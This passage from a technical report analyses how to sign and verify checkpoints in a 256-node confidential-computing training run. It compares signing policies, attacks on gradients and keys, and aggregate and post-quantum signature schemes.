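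*AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform that uses no confidential hardware and signs all its records with one key pair. Customers can upload data, a model and settings but no code, and a fixed workflow trains the model, hashes the files and signs a record of the job. The signature is therefore the platform's own claim that it did the work, and customers have to trust whoever runs it. Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether training took 13 seconds or 231. Vandendriessche and colleagues acknowledge that a stolen key could undermine the protection. They propose keeping the key in a hardware security module (a device that signs without releasing its key), replacing it regularly, and eventually giving each customer or project a separate one. A thief who stole one of those separate keys could not forge checkpoints for other customers or projects,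 but could still forge every checkpoint for that one.

*Atlas* (Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller, 2025) moves the key into the confidential environment. A client program hashes everything that enters or leaves a stage of the model's production, and signs a record of the hashes with a key generated inside the environment. Each record includes the hashes of the records for its inputs, so a verifier can trace a model back through earlier stages in an append-only log. This added less than 8% to the time taken to fine-tune two existing language models. Spoczynski and colleagues leave distributed training to future work. It would also need protocols for nodes to attest to each other and check that their state stays synchronised. Atlas could therefore supply the coordinator's signature, but not a way for the coordinator to learn the hashes of the other nodes' shards.

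A checkpoint can also be signed without a node key. *PAL\*M* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) puts hashes of an operation's inputs and outputs into the report data, so the processor signs them. The prototype ran on a single TDX machine with an H100 and added less than 11% to the running time of common operations. A coordinator could do the same with the manifest's hash. Like the roster, this protects against a stolen node key, but not against someone who controls the running coordinator.

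### A signature from every node

When all 256 nodes must sign, all four holders of each shard have to confirm it. To falsify shard 17, an attacker must control its holders, nodes 17, 81, 145 and 209. The other 252 nodes add no protection for this shard, because they cannot check its hash and will sign a manifest with a false one. A single compromised node cannot forge anything under this policy, but it can block every checkpoint by refusing to sign.

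In practice, each node signs a checkpoint once, after its eight ranks have hashed their parts of the shard, because those ranks run in the same VM and the attestation report covers that VM as a whole. *Enabling Verifiable Output Lineage for Virtualized ML Workload Execution* (Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues, 2026) assumes that nothing inside a confidential VM separates one program from another, so an attacker who can run code there can reach any data that lacks extra protection. That attacker would obtain eight rank keys as easily as one. Signatures from "all ranks", which developers may ask for, would therefore mean 2,048 signatures in the example run without adding protection against such an attacker. Each rank has a node key to itself only where every GPU has its own VM, as in Hopper's original mode.

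The weakness of this policy is availability. Suppose each node answers a request to sign with probability 0.999, independently of the others. All 256 answer with probability

0.999²⁵⁶ ≈ 0.774,

so about 23 of every 100 checkpoints lack at least one signature. A slow node can add its signature later if it has kept the hash of its shard. A dead node can't, because its key no longer exists, and the checkpoint stays incomplete forever.

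Every training step needs gradients from all nodes, so when a node dies, the run stops and has to resume from its latest checkpoint. If the node died before signing that checkpoint, a policy that requires every node's signature will reject it. The operator must then either go back to an older checkpoint and repeat the work done since, or resume from a state that the policy does not accept.

### Signatures from a subset

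Blockchains and similar systems often require slightly more than two thirds of their members to vote. In a group of 3f + 1 members, up to f may fail or lie, and 2f + 1 votes are enough for a decision. For 256 nodes, f is 85 and the rule requires 171 signatures.

This works in a blockchain because each voter has checked the whole block, but each training node has checked only one shard. The 85 nodes that need not sign can include all four holders of 21 shards, so a third of the model may have no signer.

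A dishonest coordinator can exploit this without compromising any other node. It puts false hashes for 21 shards into the manifest. The 84 nodes that hold these shards detect the mismatch and refuse to sign, but the other 172 find their own entries correct and sign, giving one more signature than the rule requires. The verifier cannot distinguish the 84 refusals from 84 crashes.

A rule that only counts signatures guarantees a signer for every shard only if it requires at least 253 signatures, so that fewer than four nodes can be missing. This would nearly always work if nodes failed independently. But a failed switch or power supply that takes four nodes offline would block the checkpoint, even if those nodes held different shards.

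Counting signatures separately for each shard is better. If one holder signs for each shard, there are 64 signatures, and if two sign, there are 128. The table compares the policies for a node that answers with probability 0.999. The third column shows how many of a shard's four holders must help a dishonest coordinator to falsify that shard.

| Signing policy | Signatures needed | Dishonest holders needed | Saves that fail the rule |
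|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator alone | 1 | 0 | 1 in 1,000 |
| All 256 nodes | 256 | 4 | 23 in 100 |
| Any 171 nodes | 171 | 0 | practically none |
| Any 253 nodes | 253 | 1 | 1 in 7,000 |
| One holder per shard | 64 | 1 | 1 in 16 billion |
| Two holders per shard | 128 | 2 | 1 in 4 million |
| Three holders per shard | 192 | 3 | 1 in 2,600 |

Real faults often hit several nodes together, so the last column is optimistic. The layout helps because neighbouring nodes, which are likely to share a rack, hold different shards. The holders of shard 17, for example, are 64 places apart. Even if nodes 0 to 63 all fail, every shard still has three holders. The rule with two holders per shard would survive the loss of two complete copies, or 128 nodes, but three failures can block it if all three nodes hold the same shard.

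If only one holder has to sign for each shard, a single compromised node that also acts as coordinator can replace its own shard with anything. Requiring two holders to sign makes this much harder. Two nodes compromised at random would hold the same shard with a probability of 3/255, or about 1.2%. An attacker who can choose the nodes has better chances, and a flaw in the image affects all four holders of a shard.

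Requiring two holders per shard also removes the dependence on one machine. The coordinator's signature has no special weight, so any other node can take over and assemble the manifest.

These 128 signatures may leave out half of the nodes, but the evidence still covers those nodes because all 256 signed the roster, and the image exchanges training data only with nodes on the roster. The manifest should include the roster's hash so that nobody can present a checkpoint with a different roster.

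### When the four copies match

Two holders can confirm the same hash only if their copies are bit-for-bit identical. The four copies in the example run should be, because they all apply the same averaged gradients. Ring all-reduce, a common way to compute the average, first sums each piece of the gradient across all nodes. It then passes each finished sum around the ring until every node has it. *Checkmate* (2025) captures gradients from the network during this second phase for backup.

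The second trip around the ring in ring all-reduce gives every node the same sum. This matters because computers round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the last bits of a sum. If each node added up the gradients itself, in its own order, the copies of the model would slowly drift apart. After receiving the sum, the nodes all apply the same update with the same program on the same type of GPU. The calculation before the averaging doesn't have to be repeatable, because every copy receives the same result.

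Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, confirmed that hardware can be this consistent. With a compiler that fixes the order of instructions, fifteen healthy nodes at a cloud provider gave exactly the same results for the same computation. Developers also rely on matching copies in production. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, describes a layout like the example's, with the model and optimizer state divided among many GPUs and the whole set replicated. Poolside periodically compares hashes to check that the replicas' weights are still identical. It trained the smaller of its two models on 2,048 GPUs, the same number as in the example.

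Some saved data differs between copies, such as random number generator states and each copy's position in the dataset, and needs separate entries in the manifest. The file format must also leave out timestamps and machine names, or identical weights will produce different hashes.

If one holder's hash differs from the other three, its hardware may be faulty or someone may have tampered with it, so the coordinator should record the mismatch instead of discarding the odd hash. If the holders split two against two, both versions have enough signatures under a two-holder rule, and the image should not build a manifest. Under a three-holder rule, two versions could not both have enough signatures.

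Two common designs do not keep four identical copies of the full checkpoint to compare. One is the distributed optimizer, which saves memory by dividing the optimizer data among the copies. According to the documentation for NeMo, NVIDIA's framework for building models, each data-parallel rank holds its own part and writes it to storage independently. The weights still exist four times, but each part of the optimizer data has only one holder. A checkpoint that the run can resume from therefore needs all 256 nodes again, so its success rate is again 77%. The finished model consists only of weights, so two holders can still confirm each of its shards.

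The other case is training in which copies of the model synchronise only loosely. *Agora* (2026) reports on a run over the internet whose copies drifted apart between rounds of averaging, and drifted further when a round partly failed. In such a run, the developers can declare one copy official and have its 64 nodes sign. All 64 would respond in about 94% of saves. If any of four copies could serve as the official one, only one save in 68,000 would leave every copy missing at least one signature. Each shard of the official copy would have only one node's signature.

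### Valid signatures on a corrupted model

It is tempting to conclude that a checkpoint with many signatures must be the result of correct training. But a corrupted node can damage the gradients before anyone signs. Let g₁ to g₄ be the four copies' gradients for shard 17. Every holder updates its weights with the average

(g₁ + g₂ + g₃ + g₄) / 4.

If node 17 sends 4t − (g₂ + g₃ + g₄) in place of g₁, this average becomes t, which can be any value. All four holders apply the altered average, compute the same hash and sign. The checkpoint gets 256 valid signatures, 255 of them from honest nodes.

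Node 17 must know the other gradients to hit t exactly. Without knowing them, it can still do damage by sending very large values, though many training programs limit the size of gradients. *Generalized Byzantine-tolerant SGD* (2018) proves that plain averaging cannot withstand even one malicious value per coordinate. The damage can also spread beyond one shard, because nodes within a copy pass intermediate results to each other. *SENTINEL* (2026), a study of training divided into successive stages, warns that corrupted values can cascade through the rest of the network.

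A faulty chip can have the same effect without an attacker. In what engineers call silent data corruption, the hardware returns a wrong result without an error message. Google estimated that this affected the training of its Gemini models every week or two. *TrainSDC* (2026) describes how a wrong value can pass through the gradients into the weights while the loss, the usual measure of progress, looks normal. Ma and colleagues trained identical models on fifteen faulty nodes and on healthy ones. In the worst case, the error in a step's gradient was 5.1% of the gradient's size. The pretraining loss remained similar, but the weights moved away from those on the healthy node.

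*From Tool State to Scientific Action* (2026) directly tests whether comparing copies reveals such an error. The experiments continued small training runs in parallel, many of them after a disturbance on one rank. In all 96 synchronised runs, the copies agreed throughout. In one of them, with eight ranks on two nodes, all 63 recorded losses matched an undisturbed reference run to the last bit, but 30,411 parameters differed. Comparing hashes between the copies could not have exposed the error, because every copy had it.

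Signatures therefore protect against a false checkpoint (files that the run did not produce) but not against false computation (a bad result that the run itself produced). Requiring several signers is still worthwhile because the two attacks need different access. An attacker must control a node during training to corrupt gradients. Someone who steals keys later cannot change past gradients but can sign false files, and under a two-holder rule the thief would need at least two keys. A replaced shard can also contain any weights the attacker chooses, while corrupted gradients can affect the weights only through the training process.

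#### Evidence that the right code ran

Attestation stops an operator from starting a node with altered training code. But an attacker who exploits a bug in a library such as PyTorch can change what the node does after it starts, and the node's attestation report will still look normal.

EVOLVE, which Chantasantitam and colleagues presented in November 2026, adds evidence about what happened after startup. It modifies a program so that nearly all its memory writes, and all function calls whose target is decided at run time, first go through a small monitor in the VM's firmware. For the operation the user requested, the monitor keeps four flags, which record that the operation started, that it finished, that no forbidden write occurred and that no forbidden call occurred. The flags go into the report data with the operation's input and output. If unrelated code in the same VM tries to overwrite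 the output, the monitor blocks the write and the evidence becomes invalid.

In a training run, this could show that only the training code had written a shard's hash before the node signed it. EVOLVE cannot do this yet. The prototype only performs inference, running small models on the CPU without an operating system. The monitor cannot detect writes made by a GPU, and NVIDIA's drivers need an operating-system kernel. Answering a request took 1.07 times as long on average for decision trees and 2.13 times as long for small neural networks. Even a complete version would accept a wrong gradient from another node, because the gradient would arrive as ordinary input to the correct program.

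#### Repeating part of the work

To detect a wrong gradient, someone has to compute it again. Repeating every step on other machines finds any error but doubles the computation. Several recent systems repeat only a random sample of steps.

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) record each training step in a signed chain and replay about 1% of the steps. Between replays, the chain includes compact fingerprints of the weights, so a trainer cannot secretly swap the weights between two recorded steps. With this scheme, training a two-billion-parameter model on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. Their practical version protects the program that signs the chain with deliberately obscured software. A confidential VM could protect that program better.

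If each step has a probability p of being replayed and k steps are wrong, the chance of catching at least one is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If each step has a p = 1% chance of being checked, an attack that needs 500 steps has a 99% chance of being detected, but one that needs only five has a 5% chance. *SENTINEL* objects to random sampling because some attacks do serious damage within a few steps. It instead compares the values that nodes exchange with running averages of earlier values. This method checks every step but can only detect values that look unusual.

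The choice of steps to repeat must stay secret until the trainer has committed to the results. In *SciCheck* (2026), the trainer first publishes a hash that covers all checkpoints from one pass over the data. The verifier then draws the segments to repeat, using a random value that didn't exist when the hash was published, such as the hash of the next block in a blockchain. The trainer has to store all the checkpoints until each draw and can delete the remaining ones afterward.

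Repeated calculations may also differ slightly because of rounding. In *Towards TEE-Certified DP*, Ge, Qu and colleagues (2026) used a confidential CPU to check gradients from unprotected GPUs, so their checks had to tolerate small differences. A dishonest trainer can hide small manipulations within that tolerance, so the system also limits the total difference it will accept. The checks added 4.4% to 14.9% to the training time of language models. In the attacks they tried, forging fewer than 50 steps brought the trainer little or no benefit, but they do not claim this for every attack. If the hardware and software are as consistent as they were on Ma and colleagues' healthy nodes, a verifier can require identical bits and leave no room for such manipulation.

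### A default for the example run

For the example run, the best default is to ask all 256 nodes to sign the manifest and to accept the checkpoint once two holders of every shard have signed. The coordinator should also keep any signatures that arrive later. With this rule, no single node can forge a shard or block a checkpoint, and a save almost never fails for lack of signatures. The job description should state the rule, so that the job identifier depends on it and the operator cannot relax it after a checkpoint has failed to meet it.

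The final checkpoint should have a stricter rule, because it contains the model that people will use and the run produces it only once. The operator can keep the nodes running until at least three, and preferably all four, holders of each shard have signed. Each node can also request a new attestation report with the manifest's hash in its report data, which protects the finished model if someone later steals the node keys.

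The coordinator's signature alone is enough for snapshots that developers use only to measure progress, but not for any checkpoint from which the run may resume. The nodes load such a checkpoint from storage that the operator controls, so an operator who stole the coordinator's key could insert false weights into a run that otherwise looks genuine.

Requiring every node to sign makes sense when the nodes belong to different organisations that each want a veto over the result. Those organisations have to accept that one crash can invalidate a checkpoint. Requiring one holder per shard to sign is the fallback when the copies don't match, or when the run has only two copies and cannot wait for both.

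If the verifier is more worried about faulty or hijacked nodes than about forged files, additional signatures are a poor use of effort. Replaying a random 1% of the steps takes roughly 1% of the run's computation, plus storage for the replays' starting states, and can detect errors that all 256 nodes would sign.

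## Combining many signatures into one

Under the default policy, each checkpoint of the example run comes with 128 to 256 signatures on the same manifest hash. The coordinator can store them as a list or combine them into one short aggregate signature, which a verifier checks against all the signers' keys together. Blockchains such as Ethereum routinely combine signatures because many computers vote on every block. No published training system appears to do this for checkpoints, so the figures for the example run are calculations, and the measurements come mostly from blockchain research.

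### The plain list

Ed25519, a common signature scheme, works with points on an elliptic curve. A program can add two points or multiply a point by a whole number, but nobody knows a practical way to get from the product back to the number. There is one fixed public point, G. A node's private key is a random number x, and its public key is X = x·G. To sign a message m, the node does three things:

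1. It hashes the message together with a secret part of its key to get a number r, and computes R = r·G.
2. It computes the challenge c = H(R ‖ X ‖ m).
3. It computes s = r + c·x and publishes R and s.

The verifier recomputes c and checks that s·G = R + c·X.

One signature takes up 64 bytes, so 256 take up 16 KB. A current processor core needs very roughly 50 to 100 microseconds per check, or 13 to 26 milliseconds for the whole list. Batch verification can cut this by about half. The verifier draws a random number zᵢ for each signature and checks a single equation, in which Σ means the sum over all signers:

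(Σ zᵢsᵢ)·G = Σ zᵢ·Rᵢ + Σ zᵢcᵢ·Xᵢ

Checking one long sum takes less work than checking 256 separate ones. The random multipliers stop errors from cancelling out. Without them, someone could raise one s by 5 and lower another by 5, and the total would still pass the check. Batching saves time but not space, because the verifier still needs every signature.

A list is also easy to work with. The coordinator can append a late signature at any time, and a bad signature doesn't affect the others.

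### BLS signatures

BLS signatures, named after Boneh, Lynn and Shacham, have no counterpart to r and R, and this makes them easy to combine. A node hashes the message to a point M on the curve and publishes σ = x·M. Checking this requires a pairing, a function e that takes two points and satisfies

e(a·P, b·Q) = e(P, Q)^(ab).

The verifier checks that e(σ, G) = e(M, X). For a genuine signature, both sides equal e(M, G)ˣ.

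If all nodes sign the same manifest, M is the same for everyone. The coordinator adds up the signatures, the verifier adds up the public keys, and one check covers them all:

e(Σ σᵢ, G) = e(M, Σ Xᵢ)

This takes two pairings, however many nodes have signed. *Class BLS12_381ProofOfPossession*, from the documentation of the Bouncy Castle cryptography library, describes the same procedure, so an operator wouldn't have to write it from scratch. The nodes don't need to communicate with each other. Each sends its signature when it is ready, and anyone can add the signatures together.

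The combined signature is as long as a single signature. Lie and Marsh (2026), in *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains*, give its length as 96 bytes in Ethereum's version and 48 bytes in a version used by the Sui blockchain, which has longer public keys. For about 1,000 signers, Kniep, Sliwinski and Wattenhofer (2026), in *Byzantine Fault-Tolerant Post-Quantum Distributed Quorum Signatures*, give times of 1 millisecond to combine the signatures and 0.3 to 0.5 milliseconds to check the result.

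#### Recording who signed

The coordinator stores a 32-byte bitmap next to the signature, with one bit per node, to indicate which keys the verifier must add up. If the bitmap marks the wrong nodes, the sum of the keys is wrong and the check fails.

The verifier can also apply the signing policy using only the bitmap. For shard 17, it requires at least two of bits 17, 81, 145 and 209 to be set, and it does the same check for the other 63 shards. Since most nodes normally sign, the verifier can add up all 256 keys once per roster, then subtract the keys of the few nodes that didn't sign.

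The coordinator includes a late signature by adding it to the total and setting the node's bit. Merging two partial totals needs more care because they may overlap. If both include node 17's signature, the sum contains it twice but the bitmap has only one bit for that node, so the check fails. Lie and Marsh point out that blockchains avoid this by keeping the individual votes and removing duplicates before adding them.

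A single bad signature also makes the total fail verification. The coordinator can check every signature on arrival, or it can check only the total and search for the bad signature if that fails. If exactly one of the 256 is bad, it can test half of the remaining candidates each time and find the bad one in eight further checks, which together take a few milliseconds. It needs the individual signatures for this search, so it should keep them until the total has passed.

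#### One signature over different messages

Before the manifest exists, each node signs the hash of its own shard. BLS can combine these signatures too, although the check gets longer:

e(Σ σᵢ, G) = e(M₀, X₀) · e(M₁, X₁) · … · e(M₂₅₅, X₂₅₅)

This takes 257 pairings, but the number can be reduced because the four holders of a shard should have the same hash. If the message contains only the job identifier, epoch, step, shard number and hash, without the node's own number, all four sign the same message, and the verifier can add their keys together before pairing. That leaves one pairing per shard and one for the signature, 65 in total. Based on Kniep and colleagues' timings, this should take no more than about 16 milliseconds.

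The coordinator can use the combined signature over shard hashes as a quick test before it writes the manifest. There is little reason to keep the combined signature afterwards, because a node already confirms the entry for its shard when it signs the manifest.

### Rogue keys

Adding up public keys opens an attack that a plain list doesn't allow. Suppose node 255 enrols last and has seen everyone else's key. It picks a number y and announces the public key

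X₂₅₅ = y·G − (X₀ + X₁ + … + X₂₅₄).

The sum of all 256 keys is now y·G. Node 255 can compute y·M by itself, and this passes as a signature from all 256 nodes.

The attack's weakness is that node 255 doesn't know the private key for X₂₅₅, which equals y minus the sum of the other 255 private keys. The usual defence is proof of possession, in which every node must sign its own public key and the enrolment service checks this signature before admitting the key. *BLS-signature* (Boneh, 2026), the current draft standard, has separate functions for making and checking the proof. It also offers message augmentation, in which each node signs its public key together with the message. All the signed messages then differ, so the verifier again needs 257 pairings.

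It is tempting to skip the proof because every node signs the roster's hash anyway. With BLS, that signature proves nothing about possession. If M is the point for the roster's hash, node 255 can wait for the other 255 signatures and then compute

σ₂₅₅ = y·M − (σ₀ + σ₁ + … + σ₂₅₄),

which is a valid signature under X₂₅₅. The proof therefore has to cover something that no other node signs, such as the node's own key, and has to use a different way of hashing to the curve from ordinary messages.

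#### When attestation is enough

An attestation report can replace the proof of possession, but only if the measured code generates the key pair itself and does not accept one from outside. Code that draws x at random and computes X = x·G has the private key, and because it chooses x independently of the other nodes' keys, X can't be a rogue key. A verifier who has read the source code and checked that the measurement matches it needs no further proof of possession.

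An image that takes its key from a configuration file or a key server gives no such assurance, because the operator could supply the value of X₂₅₅ above and still get a valid report. An image that loads unmeasured scripts, as in the attack on SCONE, gives no such assurance either.

The proof is worth having even with a suitable image. It requires one extra signature per node per roster, and it protects the verifier from a mistake in reading the code.

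Boneh, Drijvers and Neven (2018) also describe a way of combining BLS signatures that is safe from rogue keys without proof of possession. Before adding the keys together, the verifier multiplies each one by a number kᵢ, which is a hash of that key and the complete list of keys. Node 255 can't cancel out the other keys, because changing its own key changes all the multipliers. This requires a multiplication for each signer, which takes much longer than an addition.

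### Schnorr multi-signatures

Ed25519 is a type of Schnorr signature and, judging by the equation s·G = R + c·X, these can be combined as well. If the nodes add up their R values, their keys and their s values, the sums fit the same equation, provided every node used the same challenge c. But c is a hash that includes the total of all the R values, so no node can compute its s until every other node has sent its R, and the nodes therefore need at least two rounds of communication.

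#### Collecting signatures through a tree

*Keeping Authorities "Honest or Bust" with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (2015) presents CoSi, a protocol that organises these rounds for thousands of signers. The signers form a tree with the leader at the root. To start a round, the leader sends an announcement down the tree. Each signer then picks a random r, adds its R to those of its children and passes the sum up. The leader computes c from the total and sends it down, and the signers sum their values of s up the tree in the same way. Each signer can check the sums from its children and so detect a wrong one immediately. If a signer is missing, the leader rebuilds the tree without it, restarts the round and records the absence in the signature.

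In the experiments, 8,192 signers produced a combined signature in slightly over 2 seconds on average, with an artificial delay of 200 milliseconds for every round trip between two signers. All the signers ran as processes on 32 physical machines, and overloading those machines probably made the results worse than they would be on separate servers. Collecting individual signatures was faster for small groups but became impractical beyond about 256 signers.

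The example run is right at that limit, but the test conditions were harder on the list than those of a training run in one data centre. The test imitated servers around the world, whereas nodes in one data centre can reach each other in well under a millisecond. The coordinator of a training run also has minutes until the next checkpoint. It can therefore easily collect 256 signatures directly.

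#### A weakness in signing several things at once

CoSi has a more serious problem. Drijvers, Edalatnejad and colleagues, in *On the Security of Two-Round Multi-Signatures*, showed that an attacker can forge signatures if an honest signer takes part in several signing sessions at the same time. In session j, the honest signer sends Rⱼ first. The attacker can then try many values for its own contribution until it gets a challenge cⱼ that it likes. When the honest signer has answered in all sessions, the attacker adds up the answers:

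Σ sⱼ = Σ rⱼ + (Σ cⱼ)·x

This has the form of a signature whose challenge is Σ cⱼ. If the attacker has made Σ cⱼ equal to the hash for a message of its choice, the honest signer has unknowingly signed that message.

More open sessions make the search easier. Drijvers and colleagues calculated that it takes 2⁶² steps with 15 sessions, which a large cluster can manage, and fewer than 2⁴⁵ with 127. In *On the (in)security of ROS*, Benhamouda, Lepoint and colleagues then found a method that is fast on ordinary curves once there are 256 sessions. It works against CoSi and an early two-round version of MuSig. Joux, Loss and Santato (2025) reduced the number of sessions needed to 192 and broke a related scheme, blind Schnorr signatures, in a few seconds.

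A training node signs one checkpoint at a time, and its image could refuse to open two sessions at once. Drijvers and colleagues proved that CoSi is secure under this restriction if the signers also know their private keys. The example run could meet both conditions, but relying on them would be unwise because a later software change could easily allow simultaneous sessions, and safer schemes exist. One is mBCJ, which Drijvers and colleagues designed to replace CoSi. In their tests, signing with 16,384 signers took about 2 seconds.

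#### MuSig2

Bitcoin software uses MuSig2, which Nick, Ruffing and Jin (2022), in *MuSig2 for BIP340-compatible Multi-Signatures*, specify in detail. Each signer draws two random numbers, rᵢ and tᵢ, and sends out Rᵢ = rᵢ·G and Tᵢ = tᵢ·G. The combined values are

R = Σ Rᵢ + b·Σ Tᵢ and X = Σ kᵢ·Xᵢ,

where b is a hash of both sums, the combined key and the message, and the multipliers kᵢ protect against rogue keys as described above. In the second round, each signer computes c from R, X and the message and sends

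sᵢ = rᵢ + b·tᵢ + c·kᵢ·xᵢ.

The sum of these is an ordinary 64-byte signature under the key X. The number b prevents the attack on CoSi because whenever the attacker changes its contribution, both b and the honest signer's part of R change too. The attacker therefore cannot search for suitable challenges while everything else stays fixed.

The first round doesn't involve the message, so nodes can exchange these values while they train, leaving only the second round once the manifest is ready. The coordinator can do the adding without anyone having to trust it. Nick and colleagues state that a malicious coordinator can make signing fail but cannot forge a signature, even if it conspires with all signers but one.

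With MuSig2, every node whose key goes into X must complete the second round, so signing fails as often as under the policy that requires all 256 signatures. When it fails, the coordinator has to start again with the remaining nodes and new random numbers. A node that answers late also cannot add its signature to a finished one, which BLS allows.

The other drawback is that a node must never use the same pair of random numbers twice. With a plain Schnorr signature the reason is easy to see. Two answers s = r + c·x and s′ = r + c′·x with the same r reveal the private key:

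x = (s − s′) / (c − c′)

The same danger exists in MuSig2. A node that prepares its values in advance should keep them in protected memory. If it writes them to a disk that the operator controls, the operator can restore an old copy and make the node reuse them.

BLS is the better choice for combining signatures in a training run. A MuSig2 signature looks like a normal signature from one signer, which is useful for Bitcoin payments but not for an auditor who wants to know which nodes signed.

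### When combining pays

The table gives the size of the evidence for the example run when all 256 nodes sign. The last column assumes a 50-day run that saves every 15 minutes and keeps the same roster throughout.

| Evidence | 1 checkpoint | 4,800 checkpoints |
|---|---|---|
| Ed25519 list | 16 KB | 79 MB |
| MuSig2 signature and bitmap | 96 bytes | 0.5 MB |
| BLS signature and bitmap | 80 or 128 bytes | 0.4 or 0.6 MB |
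| ML-DSA-65 list (safe against quantum computers) | 847 KB | 4.1 GB |
| Manifests | 2 KB | 10 MB |
| SEV-SNP attestation reports | 303 KB | 303 KB |

With BLS, the evidence for one checkpoint shrinks by only 5%, from about 322 KB to 305 KB, because of the data in the last row. Each attestation report is 1,184 bytes, and the nodes' GPU reports and certificates add to that. The processor signs its report with ECDSA, which lacks BLS's simple way of combining signatures. A verifier who wants to repeat the enrolment checks also needs the contents of every report.

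This also leaves out the roster, which is larger with BLS because BLS public keys are longer than Ed25519 keys and the roster must also hold the proofs of possession. The longer keys and the proofs add about 29 KB, so BLS takes up more space than a list of signatures for the first checkpoint and less from the second onwards.

The reports change only when the roster does, but every checkpoint adds signatures. After 19 checkpoints, the Ed25519 signature lists are larger than all the bare reports. After 4,800, the manifests, reports and signatures total about 89 MB with Ed25519 lists and 11 MB with BLS. Manifests make up most of the 11 MB, so a shorter signature would save little.

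For the operator, 89 MB is negligible next to checkpoints of 16 TB each. Verification time doesn't matter much either. Checking 4,800 lists one signature at a time would take one or two minutes, and BLS would cut that to a few seconds, but reading and hashing a single checkpoint takes almost half an hour at 10 GB per second. Combining signatures is useful when the evidence is sent without the model, for example to a regulator who collects it from many runs, or when storage is expensive, as on a blockchain.

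Operators can also save space without special signatures. If each manifest contains the hash of the previous one, and the image signs a new manifest only when it continues from the last one the node accepted or resumed from, the newest signatures cover all earlier manifests in the chain. The operator could then delete the older signature lists and keep only the newest. To verify checkpoint 3,000 out of 4,800, a verifier would need the manifests in between, about 4 MB. This saves more space than BLS, but older checkpoints depend on the run reaching its next signed checkpoint.

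For the example run, a list of Ed25519 signatures is the sensible default. It needs no pairings or defence against rogue keys, and it still works when nodes respond late.

### Aggregation in device swarms

Since 2015, researchers have studied how to combine attestation results from small connected devices, such as sensors and industrial controllers, a problem they call swarm attestation. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (Ahmadi, Le-Papin and colleagues, 2024) compares 40 protocols and names SEDA as the first. In SEDA, the devices form a tree, and each one combines its own result with those from the devices below it. The verifier receives a single yes or no for the whole swarm.

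Such an answer is too coarse for a training run because the signing policy depends on which nodes signed. Most of the protocols that Ahmadi and colleagues compared return a list of devices instead. SANA, which followed SEDA in 2016, does this with optimistic aggregate signatures. Nearly all devices are expected to be healthy and therefore to sign the same default message. Their signatures combine as BLS signatures on a common message do. Only devices that deviate are listed with their own messages, so the amount of checking depends on the number of exceptions rather than the size of the swarm.

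This idea transfers well to checkpoints. Suppose node 17 finds that the manifest lists a different hash for its shard from the one it computed. Instead of withholding its signature, which looks like a crash, it could sign a message M′ that states its own hash. The combined check would be

e(σ, G) = e(M, Σ Xᵢ) · e(M′, X₁₇),

with the sum running over the nodes that agree. One additional pairing turns a missing signature into a recorded objection. A dishonest coordinator could still leave the objection out, so node 17 should also send it to the other holders of its shard.

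Recent work on swarms tends to use methods that need fewer resources but are less suitable here. In *ESAU* (Hsu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), each device computes a message authentication code, a short tag that depends on a secret key. The devices combine their tags with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation, so the result is as long as one tag. But the verifier needs all the secret keys to recompute the tags, and anyone with those keys can also forge them. A hospital could use this method to check nodes for itself, but could not convince a court with the result. Hsu and colleagues also note that when a combined report fails, it is hard to tell which device caused the failure.

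The swarm protocols are designed for devices with slow processors and weak radio links, which need to keep messages small. Training clusters don't really have this problem, because servers with eight GPUs can send 256 full reports without a noticeable slowdown.

### Signatures that resist quantum computers

A large quantum computer could compute a private key x from its public key X, which would break Ed25519, MuSig2 and BLS. This is a practical concern for evidence that must still be convincing in twenty years. NIST, the US standards agency, finalised two quantum-resistant signature schemes in August 2024, ML-DSA and SLH-DSA. Neither has a built-in way to combine signatures. ML-DSA-65 signatures are 3,309 bytes long, so a list of them from 256 nodes takes up nearly three times as much space as the nodes' attestation reports.

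Combining would therefore be far more useful here than with Ed25519, but the available methods are poor. Kniep and colleagues know of no quantum-resistant scheme whose combined signature stays the same size as the group grows. They collected these figures for about 1,000 signers from measurements on different hardware:

| Scheme | Combined size | Time to combine | Time to check |
|---|---|---|---|
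| Falcon-512, plain list | up to 666 KB | none | up to 40 ms |
| Falcon-512 with a LaZer proof | 70 KB | 0.5 s | 250 ms |
| Lemur | 185 KB | 1 s | 15 ms |
| leanMultisig | 400 KB | 2 to 3 s | 30 ms |
| BLS, for comparison | 48 to 192 bytes | 1 ms | 0.3 to 0.5 ms |

The size of a plain list of Falcon signatures is proportional to the number of signers, so for 256 nodes it is only 170 KB. The combined signatures shrink much more slowly as the number of signers falls. With 256 nodes, Lemur and leanMultisig would probably save no space over the list, and only the LaZer proof would be clearly smaller.

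LaZer is one of several methods that replace the signatures with a short mathematical proof that all of them were valid. Lie and Marsh criticise such a proof for Falcon signatures because a late signature normally means computing a new proof. This is a problem for a blockchain that finishes blocks every few seconds, but a training run could wait a few minutes for late signatures and compute the proof once.

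Falcon itself has two drawbacks. As of May 2026, its standard was not expected until late 2026 or early 2027. Signing also uses floating-point arithmetic, and researchers have extracted information about the key by measuring power consumption on small chips. Such attacks could be relevant to a confidential VM because the operator has physical access to the server.

Lie and Marsh consider hash-based schemes the closest replacement for BLS, in particular leanSig, which researchers developed for Ethereum. They put its combined signatures at tens of kilobytes, far below the 400 KB that Kniep and colleagues list for leanMultisig, so the size evidently depends heavily on the parameters. These schemes use a new one-time key for each signature, and reusing a key can allow forgeries. Blockchain operators worry that a server restarted from an old backup will reuse a key. The example nodes avoid that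 case because their keys exist only in memory and disappear when the VM stops.

One-time keys also help in training because, if a node erases each key after use, someone who breaks into it later can't backdate signatures. Chipmunk, which Lie and Marsh rate as the best scheme built directly on lattices (the mathematical structures behind ML-DSA), offers the same protection. Its signers must agree on a numbered time step, and the number of steps is fixed at the start. Checkpoint numbers would work well as time steps, and 8,192 steps would cover the 4,800 checkpoints above.

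#### Signing only part of the message

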